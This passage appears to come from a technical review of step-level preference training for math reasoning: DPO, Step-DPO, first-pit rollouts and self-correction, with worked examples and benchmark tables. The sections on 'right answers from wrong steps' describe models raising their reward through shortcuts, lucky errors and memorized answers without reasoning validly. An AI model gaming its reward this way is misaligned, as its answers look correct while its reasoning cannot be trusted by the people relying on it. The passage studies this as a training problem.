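The DPO loss depends on the steps only through this sum. If the log-probability of any rejected step falls slightly, the loss falls by $\beta\,\sigma(-\text{margin})$ times that amount. At the start of training with $\beta = 0.1$, this weight is 0.05 for all six steps, so the false division in step 4 has the same weight as the correct multiplication in step 1. Raising the log-probability of any step in the chosen solution lowers the loss at the same rate.

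### Does DPO lower the sound opening steps?

A common objection to DPO is that rejecting a whole solution may penalize the correct steps before the error. *Full-Step-DPO* (2025) traces this objection to *Step-DPO* (Lai, Tian and colleagues, 2024). Whether those steps are penalized depends on the other solution in the pair.

Suppose the chosen solution has the same first three steps and then continues with 192 ÷ 12 = 16. Each shared step follows the same text in both solutions, so its two terms in the margin are equal and cancel. If training changes the log-probability of the shared steps by −4, of the chosen ending by +3 and of the rejected ending by −7, the margin is 0.1 × [(−4 + 3) − (−4 − 7)] = 1.0. With a change of −40 for the shared steps, the margin would still be 1.0. The loss therefore does not directly raise or lower the probability of the shared steps, although that probability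 can still change because training on the later steps updates the same parameters.

*Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) argues that comparing whole solutions assigns credit poorly because wrong solutions may share long correct openings with right ones. If the openings match word for word, a long one helps because it leaves fewer steps to compare. Step-DPO uses this by comparing only the next step after a shared opening.

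Suppose the trainer samples the two solutions independently. The chosen one begins with the eggs per hen, 5 × 4 = 20, and the rejected one with the eggs per week, 12 × 5 = 60. Both openings are correct, but because they differ, their contributions to the gradient don't cancel. Suppose also that the model picks the weekly opening 60% of the time and the per-hen opening 40%, and that each has its own score, which training can adjust freely. One gradient step of size 4 raises the per-hen score by 4 × 0.05 = 0.2 and lowers the weekly score by the same amount. The probability of the weekly opening drops from 0.60 to 0.50, although it contains no mistake.

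| Step of the rejected solution | Sound? | Weight with a shared opening | Weight with independent solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. 12 × 5 = 60 | Yes | 0 | −0.05 |
| 2. 60 × 4 = 240 | Yes | 0 | −0.05 |
| 3. 240 − 48 = 192 | Yes | 0 | −0.05 |
| 4. 192 ÷ 12 = 15 | No | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| 5. 15 × 3 = 45 | Correct sum, wrong input | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| 6. 45 − 10 = 35 | Correct sum, wrong input | −0.05 | −0.05 |

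*Weights are for the start of training with β = 0.1.*

The objection therefore holds for independently sampled pairs but not for pairs with an identical opening. Even when the openings are identical, DPO does not penalize only step 4, because it lowers the probability of the correct calculations in steps 5 and 6 just as much.

Many real pairs fall in between. Exact cancellation ends at the first token that differs, even if only the wording differs. After that, steps with the same content cancel in part, and how much they cancel depends on how similarly the network processes the two contexts.

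### Right answers from wrong steps

The opposite error occurs when a flawed solution reaches the right answer and training reinforces its faulty steps. In the made-up cookie solution, for example, two wrong calculations cancel each other out.

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) gives a real example. A model had to work out how many face masks someone uses every two days. It correctly found that the person uses six a day, then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and multiplied by two, which gave the right answer.

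*Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sorts solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning into six types. In one type, the error doesn't affect the answer, as when a model finds x = −5 instead of 5 but the question asks for |x|. In another, a false method happens to work, such as crossing out the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4. A "miracle step" is a correct result that appears abruptly, with no valid derivation.

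Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, use a simple formula to show how this affects training. Let $v$ be the probability that the model reasons validly and $\epsilon$ the probability that invalid reasoning still gives the right answer. If valid reasoning always succeeds, the expected reward is

$$v + \epsilon(1 - v).$$

Training is supposed to raise $v$, but it can also raise the reward by increasing $\epsilon$, which happens when the model learns tricks that produce right answers without valid reasoning.

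### How often correct answers have flawed reasoning

Several groups have measured this. *ProcessBench* (2024) covers four sets of mathematics problems of increasing difficulty. In *Right Is Not Enough* (2025), Guo, Yang and colleagues had mathematics graduate students check solutions to competition problems. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) applied a reasoning score to three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues labeled solutions to physics problems from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions.

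| Source | Models | Problems | Correct answers with flawed reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProcessBench | Various | GSM8K | 3.5% |
| ProcessBench | Various | MATH | 18.8% |
| ProcessBench | Various | OlympiadBench | 32.2% |
| ProcessBench | Various | Omni-MATH | 51.8% |
| Guo and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B | Competition mathematics | 50.4% |
| Ye and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Mathematics | 26.3% |
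| When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons | Three small models | GSM8K | 44–63% |
| When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons | Three small models | ARC | 46–61% |
| Yeadon and colleagues | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Physics | 15.6% |

The share of correct answers with flawed reasoning rises steeply with difficulty. In Guo and colleagues' sample, none of the 13 correct answers to International Mathematical Olympiad problems had sound reasoning. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues found the same trend in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) when they checked correct answers from a single model by hand. On hard competition problems, *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found more skipped steps and logical errors in solutions from general models than in those from mathematical models.

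The estimates also depend on what counts as a flaw. The gap between the two GSM8K results is probably too large for differences between models to explain fully. Yeadon and colleagues found errors in 24 of 154 solutions with correct answers, but only two had a substantive failure in the argument for the answer. Eight errors were in ideas that the model was exploring or later repaired, seven were in side remarks, and seven were in calculations that did not change the result. The two failed arguments matter most for accuracy, but DPO reinforces every step of a chosen solution, so it would reinforce the other 22 errors too.

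Mang and colleagues tested stronger models on 32 questions for which every correct answer from a 4-billion-parameter model had contained flawed reasoning. GPT-5 made reasoning errors in 4 of its 29 correct answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 8 of 27 and o4-mini in 12 of 25. The questions were deliberately chosen to be hard, so these rates are not typical.

### Guessing on multiple-choice questions

A blind guess among four options is correct with probability $\epsilon = 0.25$. If a model reasons validly on 40% of questions and guesses on the rest, its accuracy is 0.40 + 0.25 × 0.60 = 55%, and 27% of its correct answers are guesses. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, which is more plausible for numerical answers, only 1.5% of its correct answers are guesses.

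Guessing also changes which questions enter the training data. A numerical problem that the model cannot solve seldom yields a correct sample, so it usually contributes no pairs. A four-option question that the model cannot answer still yields seven or eight correct guesses out of 30 samples, enough for a full set of pairs in which the chosen reasoning is no better than the rejected reasoning. These pairs mostly add noise, because a given piece of bad reasoning is as likely to appear in the chosen sample as in the rejected one.

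### Why length makes it harder

Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, points out that a 100-step solution with 99% accuracy per step has 99 correct steps on average but only a 37% chance of being entirely correct. If any error makes the final answer wrong, a failed 100-step solution has an average of about 41 correct steps before its first error, compared with about 2.5 in a failed six-step solution with the same accuracy per step.

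Longer solutions do not share proportionally longer openings. If each step has a 50% chance of being worded identically in two independent samples, given that all earlier steps matched, the samples share about one opening step on average, whether the solution has six steps or 100.

Emadi also proves that, under certain assumptions, the link between an early step and the outcome weakens exponentially with the number of steps in between. In an example from chip manufacturing, each stage weakens the signal by 15%, and 10,000 test results can reveal faults up to about 47 stages before the end. With a loss of 10% per stage, the limit is 72 stages. The theorem assumes that later steps blur the difference between good and bad earlier ones. This assumption fits reasoning in which a model often repairs its mistakes, but not the egg problem, where nothing after step 4 removes the error.

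Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) are more favorable to outcome supervision. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, they prove that it needs at most polynomially more data than process supervision as solutions get longer, if the data cover good solutions well enough. Emadi replies that this condition fails in long reasoning because the coverage required grows exponentially with length.

Even polynomial growth can mean needing many more examples. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) estimates that process supervision needs 6.7 times fewer examples than outcome supervision for 20-step solutions and 21.7 times fewer for 100-step solutions. Both figures equal $n/\ln n$ for $n$ steps, which is compatible with Jia and colleagues' result.

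### What many samples reveal

A single pair cannot separate sound steps from faulty ones, but faulty steps should appear more often in losing solutions. Over many pairs, outcome labels therefore carry information about steps. For independently sampled pairs at the start of training, the average push on the score of step $u_k$ is

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{P(u_{\le k})\,\bigl[q(u_{\le k}) - q(u_{<k})\bigr]}{p(1-p)}.$$

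Here $P(u_{\le k})$ is the share of samples that begin with these $k$ steps, $q$ is the accuracy of samples with a given beginning, and $p$ is the model's overall accuracy on the problem. The difference in brackets is the step's advantage, or how much the step changes the expected success rate.

Suppose the model solves the egg problem 80% of the time, whichever opening it picks. The advantage of the weekly opening is then zero, and the pushes on it cancel over many pairs. Suppose also that the model makes the false division in 10% of the solutions that reach step 4 this way, and never gets the right answer afterwards. The advantage of that division is then −0.8, and the average push on it is 0.05 × 0.06 × (−0.8) ÷ 0.16 = −0.015 per pair.

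This distinction is hard to see in small samples. With ten independent pairs, chance typically moves the sound opening by about 0.011 per pair in either direction, nearly as much as the push on the error. With 1,000 pairs in which the same choice recurs, this random movement shrinks to about 0.001 per pair. A sound step can still lose probability on average if it leads this model to the right answer less often than the alternatives do.

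Experiments support the idea that a solution's outcome carries information about its steps. In *Beyond Generation and Accuracy* (2026), a study of geometry problems, correct solutions did better than incorrect ones on all four measures of the solving process. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) found that a wrong first step usually leads to a wrong final answer.

Uesato and colleagues trained a reward model, without step labels, to predict after each step whether the final answer would be right. Its predictions agreed with human judgments of the steps 85% of the time, but with the outcomes only 77% of the time. They suspect that recognizing sound steps is easier for the model than working out the answer. Another possible reason is that some mistakes can't be predicted from earlier steps. The first three steps of the egg solution give no sign of the slip in step 4, so the model may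 rate them as correct, as a person would.

Training directly on answers used this information less effectively. A model trained on its own solutions with correct answers had flawed reasoning in 19.8% of its correct test answers, compared with 11.4% for a model trained on human solutions, though their accuracy was similar. The rate was 12.4% when the reward model chose only the test answers and 5.5% when it also chose the training solutions. These experiments used SFT rather than DPO, and the error rates are noisy.

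Uesato and colleagues caution that their result may depend on the type of problem, because wrong steps in mathematics seldom lead to right answers. Averaging can cancel out lucky accidents, but not a shortcut that works consistently. Mang and colleagues asked a model for answers without any reasoning. Its 64 likeliest responses included the correct answer for 83% of the problems whose solutions had miracle steps, compared with 63% of those whose solutions had other flaws. They suspect that the model had memorized some of the answers. Jumping to a remembered answer has a positive advantage, so training on more samples would reinforce it.

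## Step-DPO: preferring one next step over another

When two solutions begin with identical steps, those steps cancel out of the DPO margin, but every later step still gets the preferred or rejected label of its whole solution. Lai and colleagues designed Step-DPO to compare only the first step that differs. Its loss favors a correct next step over an incorrect one, given the problem and the correct steps so far.

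### The loss

Let $s_{<k}$ be the correct opening, $s_w$ the correct next step and $s_l$ the incorrect one. The loss for one pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Step-DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(s_w \mid x, s_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_w \mid x, s_{<k})} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(s_l \mid x, s_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_l \mid x, s_{<k})}\right).$$

This formula is the ordinary DPO loss for responses $s_w$ and $s_l$, with the problem and the opening joined into one prompt, $x' = (x, s_{<k})$. The derivation of DPO doesn't require the prompt to end where the question ends, or the response to be a complete solution. The loss therefore still starts at 0.693, and existing DPO software can compute it.

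The difference from DPO on whole solutions shows up in the margin. If two full solutions share their first $k-1$ steps, their DPO margin is

$$\bigl[d_k(y_w) - d_k(y_l)\bigr] + \Bigl[\sum_{j>k} d_j(y_w) - \sum_{j>k} d_j(y_l)\Bigr],$$

where $d_j$ is the implicit reward of step $j$. Step-DPO keeps only the first bracket. In the egg problem, it pushes down the false division 192 ÷ 12 = 15 and puts no direct pressure on the correct calculations 15 × 3 = 45 and 45 − 10 = 35. It also stops rewarding the steps that follow the correct division.

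Likelihood displacement remains possible because the loss still depends only on the gap between the two steps. The risk should be smaller than with whole solutions, since ending the response at that step removes most of the shared text that comes after an error. However, two versions of one step can still share many words, and Lai and colleagues add no likelihood term.

### From wrong solutions to step pairs

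Lai and colleagues start from problems with known answers. They end their prompt with "Let's think step by step. Step 1:" so that the model numbers its steps. They then keep the solutions whose final answer is wrong, and a person or GPT-4 reads each solution from the top and stops at the first error. That step becomes the rejected one, and everything before it becomes the opening.

The model then writes several continuations from the opening. A program keeps those that reach the right answer, and the first step of one of these becomes the chosen step. Since a wrong step can still lead to a right answer, a person or GPT-4 may also check the chosen step. The model writes both steps in a pair, and the labeller only judges them.

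The dataset has about 10,000 pairs. Its problems come from material left over after SFT and from AQuA, a collection of algebra word problems.

This procedure favors errors that the model could have avoided. If a continuation from the opening succeeds with probability $q$, at least one of eight succeeds with probability $1-(1-q)^8$. That is 99.6% for $q = 0.5$ but only 15% for $q = 0.02$, and an opening without a successful continuation yields no pair. Lai and colleagues observe that the trained model "does well in correcting minor mistakes", as one would expect from such data.

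### A sound plan with an arithmetic slip

One of their published pairs comes from a problem that asks for the least positive integer $x$ with

$$x + 4609 \equiv 2104 \pmod{12},$$

meaning that both sides leave the same remainder when divided by 12. The opening correctly rewrites this as $x \equiv 2104 - 4609$ and calculates −2505. The two versions of step 4 then take different routes:

- The chosen step divides −2505 by 12, gets a remainder of −9, and adds 12 to reach 3.
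- The rejected step adds multiples of 12 until the number is positive, and writes −2505 + 12 · 210 = 30.

The plan in the rejected step is sound, since adding multiples of 12 never changes the remainder. Its only error is in the arithmetic. The product 12 · 210 is 2520, so the sum should be 15, which leaves the correct remainder of 3. The model instead carried on from 30 and answered 6.

Step-DPO lowers the probability of the whole rejected step, including its plan. For example, suppose the model picks each plan half the time, gets the sum wrong 20% of the time when it adds multiples of 12, and has a separate, freely adjustable score for each choice. With $\beta = 0.4$, one gradient step of size 1 on this pair cuts the probability of the arithmetic slip from 20% to 15%, but it also cuts the probability of the sound plan from 50% to 40%.

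If both plans work equally well, these pushes cancel over enough pairs, but 10,000 pairs spread over many kinds of problem may have too little repetition for that. The trainer could avoid this by choosing a successful continuation that follows the same plan as the rejected step.

### Results on MATH and GSM8K

Lai and colleagues compared DPO and Step-DPO on two models, using 5,000 training pairs each time. The scores are percentages on the 5,000-problem MATH test set.

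| Model | Before | DPO | Step-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B after SFT | 54.8 | 55.0 | 55.8 |
| Qwen2-72B after SFT | 61.7 | 62.5 | 64.1 |

Step-DPO beat DPO by 0.8 points (40 of 5,000 problems) on the 7B model and by 1.6 points (80 problems) on the 72B model. How much of this could be chance depends on how often exactly one of the two versions of a model, DPO or Step-DPO, gets a problem right. If that happens on 500 problems, chance typically shifts the difference by about 22 problems in either direction. If it happens on 1,000, the shift is about 32. In both cases the 72B result is hard to attribute to chance, while the 7B result could well be noise. These figures leave out variation between training runs, and Lai and colleagues give only one score per model.

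Step-DPO's lead over DPO may not come entirely from ignoring later steps. If the two solutions in each DPO pair did not share their opening steps, Step-DPO also benefited from not penalizing sound opening steps.

On held-out pairs, the DPO models were worse at telling preferred outputs from rejected ones, and their margins leveled off early. Lai and colleagues take this as a sign that DPO fails to locate the errors. This interpretation fits the accuracy results, though ranking two given outputs is easier than solving a problem.

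With the full 10,000 pairs, they trained eight models:

| Model | MATH before | MATH after | GSM8K before | GSM8K after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath-RL, 7B | 51.7 | 53.2 | 88.2 | 88.7 |
| DeepSeekMath-Base-SFT, 7B | 52.9 | 54.1 | 86.7 | 86.7 |
| Qwen2-7B-SFT | 54.8 | 55.8 | 88.2 | 88.5 |
| Qwen1.5-32B-SFT | 54.9 | 56.9 | 90.0 | 90.9 |
| Qwen2-57B-A14B-SFT | 54.6 | 56.5 | 89.8 | 90.0 |
| Llama-3-70B-SFT | 56.9 | 59.5 | 92.2 | 93.3 |
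| Qwen2-72B-SFT | 61.7 | 64.7 | 92.9 | 93.9 |
| Qwen2-72B-Instruct | 69.4 | 70.8 | 92.4 | 94.0 |

Doubling the number of pairs left Qwen2-7B at 55.8% on MATH and raised Qwen2-72B from 64.1% to 64.7%, so most of the benefit came from the first 5,000 pairs. Among the SFT models, the larger ones gained more. Lai and colleagues suggest that large models have ability that SFT does not bring out. Alternatively, large models may find a correct continuation more often, so that pairs about avoidable errors suit them better. Qwen2-72B-Instruct gained only 1.4 points, perhaps because it had already had preference training.

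Other choices can easily outweigh an effect of this size. The Instruct model's published score on MATH was 59.7%, but it reached 69.4% with Lai and colleagues' prompt before any further training. Step-DPO then brought it to 70.8%, so the prompt raised the score almost seven times as much as Step-DPO did. The trained model does surpass GPT-4-1106, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro, as the abstract points out, but the best of those three scored 67.7%, so the model was already ahead of them before Step-DPO with the same prompt.

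Another experiment compared correct steps sampled from the model with corrections written by GPT-4. Qwen2-7B reached 55.8% with its own steps and 55.1% with GPT-4's. Lai and colleagues explain that GPT-4's wording is much less likely under the model, and that the gradient fades before training can make it likely. This can happen because both steps share the weight $\sigma(-\text{margin})$, which shrinks once the rejected step becomes improbable. The explanation is plausible, and it fits Yan and colleagues' experiments on MATH, where training helped Baichuan2-13B only when both solutions came from the closely related 33B model. But a gap of 35 problems on one 7B model is weak evidence on its own.

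The competition results are weaker still. On the 30 problems of the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), Qwen2-72B-SFT went from one correct answer to three, while Qwen2-72B-Instruct went from five to four. The score of a model with a true success rate of one in six would typically vary by two problems between such exams. Lai and colleagues describe performance on competition problems as significantly enhanced, but the AIME scores cannot support that claim. On Odyssey-MATH, another set of competition problems, the two models gained 2.8 and 3.1 points.

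### A rerun with the same pairs

*Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* tests Step-DPO on seven models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using Lai and colleagues' 10,000 pairs. Step-DPO raised MATH accuracy on all seven, by 0.1 to 1.4 points, with an average gain of 0.9. On GSM8K the average gain was 0.3 points, and three models scored the same or slightly lower.

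Accuracy on MATH rose in all 15 before-and-after comparisons in the two papers, so a small but real benefit is likely, even though few of the individual gains would be convincing alone. These comparisons are with the untrained model, so they add no evidence that step pairs work better than pairs of whole solutions.

Results on unfamiliar problems varied more. Scores changed by −0.5 to +9.6 points on 385 problems from the 2023 Chinese university entrance exam, and by −1.5 to +7.7 points on 272 undergraduate science problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct gained the most on both sets.

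### What counts as a step

In Lai and colleagues' data, a step is the text the model writes between one "Step" label and the next. The model therefore chooses where each step ends, and nothing ensures that a step contains a single inference. Step-DPO reduces to DPO if the whole solution is one step. If each token is a step, the labeller has to make judgments that make little sense, such as whether the word "we" is correct.

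The step boundary determines what the loss compares in the congruence pair. If the model had stated its plan in step 4 and done the sum in step 5, the first error would have been in step 5. The plan would then have been part of the shared opening, and the loss would have compared two calculations made under the same plan.

The two steps in that pair also differ in length and in how much of the problem they solve. The chosen step is several sentences long and reaches the final answer, a remainder of 3. The rejected step is a single line, and the original solution needed two more steps to reach its answer of 6. The loss sums log-probabilities over all tokens in a step, so it mixes the difference in correctness with the difference in length.

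Numbered steps also suit direct solutions better than exploratory ones. A model that reasons at length may try an idea, notice that it fails and go back. The first false statement is sometimes part of a search that reaches the right answer, and using it as the rejected step could discourage the model from searching.

### Mistakes in locating the error

The survey by Liu and colleagues groups Step-DPO with methods that use the judgment of stronger language models. *Full-Step-DPO*, which instead trains on scores for every step, criticizes Step-DPO's heavy reliance on people or GPT-4. Relying on a stronger model is inexpensive when one is available, but developers of the strongest models have no stronger model to use. Labellers also make mistakes, and in Step-DPO the consequences depend on the direction of the mistake.

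Suppose the labeller flags an error in the egg solution too early, at the correct step 240 − 48 = 192. The model writes new continuations from 240, and the successful ones probably begin with the same subtraction, worded differently. The pair then teaches the model to prefer one wording of the same step over another.

Flagging the error too late can do more harm. If the labeller overlooks 192 ÷ 12 = 15 and flags step 5 instead, the opening contains the error. A continuation can then reach the right answer of 38 dollars only by correcting the division or by making a second mistake that cancels the first, such as 15 × 3 = 48. Both kinds of continuation pass the answer check, so the false multiplication becomes the chosen step unless someone catches it.

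A second check on the chosen step reduces this risk, but Rao and colleagues found that language models used as checkers can miss many errors. An alternative is to drop the labeller and judge a step by how often continuations from it succeed.

### After the first error

Step-DPO trains on one step per wrong solution, so it doesn't train the model to finish after the correct step, and it discards any later mistakes in the rejected solution. *CPL* (2024) acknowledges that first-error pairs may give more accurate preferences, but argues that they explore too little of the possible reasoning. This objection has some merit, since every pair comes from a step where the model happened to go wrong in one particular sample.

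The method also doesn't train the model to recover from a mistake. Every opening is supposed to be correct, so the model learns to avoid incorrect steps but not how to continue after writing one. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* adds a second stage to teach this, called Self-Fix Step-DPO (SFS-DPO), which includes the incorrect step in the prompt. The chosen response is a phrase such as "Wait, this doesn't seem right", followed by the correct step. The rejected response is the next step of the original wrong solution, which builds on the error.

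The loss is again DPO's, with a longer prompt. The paper derives 8,416 preference pairs from Lai and colleagues' dataset, so it needs no new labels. A variant, SFS-DPO-R, inserts GPT-4o's explanation of the error.

| Training | Average gain on MATH | Average gain on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Step-DPO | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Step-DPO, then SFS-DPO | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| Step-DPO, then SFS-DPO-R | 1.4 | 0.9 |

*Gains are in points over the starting model, averaged over seven models.*

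In one example of the intended behavior, Courtney reports an audience of 48, which overstates the true number by 20%. Qwen2-7B-Instruct takes 20% off 48, gets 38.4 people and rounds to 38. After SFS-DPO-R training, the model makes the same mistake, rejects the result because an audience cannot include a fraction of a person, and starts again with 48 = 1.2$x$, which gives 40.

The improvement over Step-DPO is small, and the additional pairs could account for part of it. The paper marks some differences as significant under McNemar's test, including the increase from 87.6% to 88.0% for Qwen2-7B-SFT on GSM8K. The test considers only the problems that exactly one of the two models solves. The increase amounts to five or six problems out of 1,319, and it is significant only if there are at most eight such problems. So few would be surprising after four more epochs of training.

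The evidence that the first stage matters is stronger. When the researchers skipped Step-DPO and trained Qwen2-7B-SFT on self-correction alone, it scored 53.1% on MATH, below both its starting point of 53.9% and the 55.6% it reached with both stages. Mixing the two kinds of training gave 53.3%. Qwen2-7B-Instruct also did best with the two stages in order. Their explanation is that a model still poor at judging steps learns little from being asked to judge and repair them at the same time.

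More frequent self-correction also did not lead to higher accuracy. Two earlier self-correction methods, applied to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, flagged about half of all incorrect steps, while SFS-DPO flagged a third. Yet SFS-DPO scored 51.0% on MATH, while the other two scored 48.5% and 48.7%, both below the original model's 50.4%.

### Separate pairs for plans and calculations

The congruence pair penalized a good plan because the sum was wrong. *Enhancing Language Model Reasoning with Structured Multi-Level Modeling* uses a design that could prevent this, although its stated aim is to keep long solutions on course. A planner, a small add-on to the language model, writes a short description of the next step, including its goal. The language model itself then acts as the executor and writes the details. The planner's Step-DPO pairs compare two descriptions after the same history, while the executor's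 compare two detailed versions of a step under the same description. With "add multiples of 12 until the number is positive" as the description, an executor pair could contrast 15 with 30 without penalizing the plan.

DeepSeek-V3, a larger model, divides the initial SFT solutions into steps, so the boundaries no longer depend on how the trained model numbers its work. Training then runs for four rounds with new pairs. The trainer selects these pairs by the success of sampled continuations instead of a labeller's judgment. The table compares this multi-level method with three others that start from SFT and use the same training problems. One is GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores each sampled response against the average of its group.

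| Model and benchmark | DPO | Step-DPO | GRPO | Multi-level Step-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, MATH-500 | 76.5 | 81.4 | 82.1 | 86.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, AIME 2024 | 12.0 | 24.0 | 25.2 | 31.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 87.4 | 88.5 | 89.7 | 94.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-Math-7B, AIME 2024 | 36.0 | 48.5 | 46.5 | 58.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 74.1 | 82.4 | 86.5 | 91.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AIME 2024 | 32.4 | 42.6 | 42.0 | 53.2 |

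*Accuracy in percent, averaged over eight samples per problem.*

Here Step-DPO beats DPO by 1 to 8 points on MATH-500 and by 10 to 13 on AIME, far more than in Lai and colleagues' experiments. The solutions are much longer, up to 8,192 tokens, and their first errors occur at widely varying positions, so judging the whole solution is less informative. Fresh sampling alone cannot explain the gap, because the DPO baseline also ran for four rounds. Step-level pairs take more computation to build, since the trainer has to sample continuations from each candidate step.

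The AIME set has only 30 problems, but the gap is similar for all three models. Step-DPO also performed about as well as GRPO, scoring higher on some rows and lower on others. Within the multi-level system, replacing Step-DPO with DPO cut Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 91.5% to 78.2% on MATH-500 and from 53.2% to 38.1% on AIME. This is the best evidence so far that step pairs can improve accuracy by much more than a point or two, though these pairs were chosen by sampling and were not the first-error pairs of the original method.

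*Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (Mohsin, Umer and Fox, 2026) similarly separates choosing a method from carrying it out. In CU-DPO, the model attempts each problem with eight strategies, such as working backwards or using algebra, and a language model grades every attempt from 0 to 1. The first phase trains the model to prefer the best attempt over the other seven. The second phase is meant to compare better and worse executions of one strategy, often by pairing a flawed attempt with a repaired version. In practice the separation looks incomplete, because only about a quarter of the second-phase pairs include a repaired attempt and the most common combinations mix two strategies.

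They report these results for an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, on three sets of advanced mathematics problems:

| Training | DeepMath | HARDMath2 | ProofNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.2 | 42.1 | 38.5 |
| DPO | 65.3 | 43.2 | – |
| Step-DPO | 66.8 | 44.3 | 40.1 |
| CU-DPO | 69.8 | 48.7 | 44.2 |
| CU-DPO, then Step-DPO | 71.9 | 51.2 | 46.3 |

Mohsin and colleagues conclude that the choice of strategy is the main bottleneck and that step-level training fixes a different kind of failure. The order of the rows is consistent with this, and CU-DPO beat Step-DPO on all three test sets for each of the seven models they tested. But each set has only 150 problems, so a single score has a sampling error of about four points, and the results for the seven models are not independent because they come from the same problems.

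Their Step-DPO baseline also differs from Lai and colleagues' method. It uses one step-by-step solution for each of 450 training problems, and a process reward model trained on those same problems labels the steps. Each pair contains two chains that diverge at some step, and the preferred chain stays correct through that step. CU-DPO trains on 5,830 pairs drawn from eight attempts per problem and their repairs. Part of CU-DPO's lead may therefore come from more varied data, and the comparison provides little evidence about how it would fare against Step-DPO trained on 10,000 pairs with carefully located first errors.

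## Finding the decisive steps by sampling continuations

Step-DPO needs a person or GPT-4 to find the first wrong step. If the correct final answer is known, a trainer can find that step by sampling instead. The model finishes the solution several times from the end of each step, and a program counts how many of these continuations, or rollouts, reach the right answer. If the share of correct rollouts drops sharply after a step, the solution probably went wrong there.

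The expected share is the step's Q-value, and its change from one step to the next is the advantage. For step $u_k$ of a solution to problem $x$,

$$Q(u_k) = P(\text{right answer} \mid x, u_{\le k}), \qquad A(u_k) = Q(u_k) - Q(u_{k-1}).$$

Both quantities depend on the model that writes the rollouts. Suppose a model writes eight rollouts from each point of the faulty egg solution, whose fourth step gets 192 ÷ 12 wrong:

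| Rollouts start after | Right answers out of 8 | Estimated Q-value | Estimated advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The problem | 6 | 0.75 | – |
| 1. 12 × 5 = 60 | 6 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 2. 60 × 4 = 240 | 7 | 0.875 | +0.125 |
| 3. 240 − 48 = 192 | 6 | 0.75 | −0.125 |
| 4. 192 ÷ 12 = 15 | 0 | 0 | −0.75 |
| 5. 15 × 3 = 45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Step 4 stands out, but the small changes at steps 2 and 3 could easily be sampling noise. If the true success rate is 0.8, an estimate from eight rollouts has a standard error of 0.14, and the difference between two such estimates has a standard error of 0.20. Reducing the standard error of a single Q-value to 0.05 would take 64 rollouts.

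The table requires 48 rollouts, which contain 168 steps in total, 28 times as many as the solution. With eight rollouts per step, this ratio is $4(n+1)$ for a solution of $n$ steps, so it reaches 404 for 100 steps. Most methods therefore use few rollouts per step or avoid testing every step.

### The first pit

*Self-Explore* samples four continuations after each step of a wrong solution and looks for the first step from which none reaches the right answer. It calls this step the first pit. In the egg solution, the first pit is step 4. If every step leads to at least one success, it discards the solution.

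The steps before the pit become part of the prompt, and the pit alone is the rejected response. The chosen response is a successful continuation from the same point, running all the way to the final answer. The paper compared this design with three others by training DeepSeekMath-7B on each:

| Chosen response | Rejected response | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole correct solution | Whole wrong solution | 74.8 | 34.9 |
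| Whole successful continuation | First pit | 78.5 | 37.7 |
| First step of the continuation | First pit | 75.7 | 35.8 |
| Whole successful continuation | First pit and all later steps | 75.9 | 36.8 |

*Accuracy in percent.*

The third design has the same form as Step-DPO. Keeping the whole continuation added 2.7 points on GSM8K and 1.9 on MATH, perhaps because it also teaches the model to finish the solution. Including the later steps in the rejected response lowered the scores by 2.6 and 0.9 points, which supports leaving them out.

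*Step-Controlled DPO* (2024) still includes those later steps in the loss. It randomly mixes two kinds of training pair. In the first kind, the two solutions share their first $k$ steps, and the loss covers both solutions from step $k+1$ onward. The second kind contrasts whole solutions, as in standard DPO, and is meant to shape the general form of the model's answers.

On three 7-billion-parameter models, *Self-Explore* beat SFT by 10 to 13 points on GSM8K and by 2 to 3.5 on MATH. Some of this gain comes from an earlier round of training on the models' own correct solutions. The effect of the pairs is clearer in the table's MATH results, where DPO on whole solutions raised DeepSeekMath-7B's score by only 0.1 points, while first-pit pairs raised it by 2.9 from the same starting model. First-pit pairs also worked better than whole-solution pairs with two other preference losses, IPO and KTO.

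### Matching eight times as much synthetic data

In *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024) measured how much a model gains from training on wrong solutions. They had GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro write and solve new problems modeled on the GSM8K and MATH training sets. They then fine-tuned DeepSeekMath-7B and Llama-2-7B on increasing amounts of this synthetic data.

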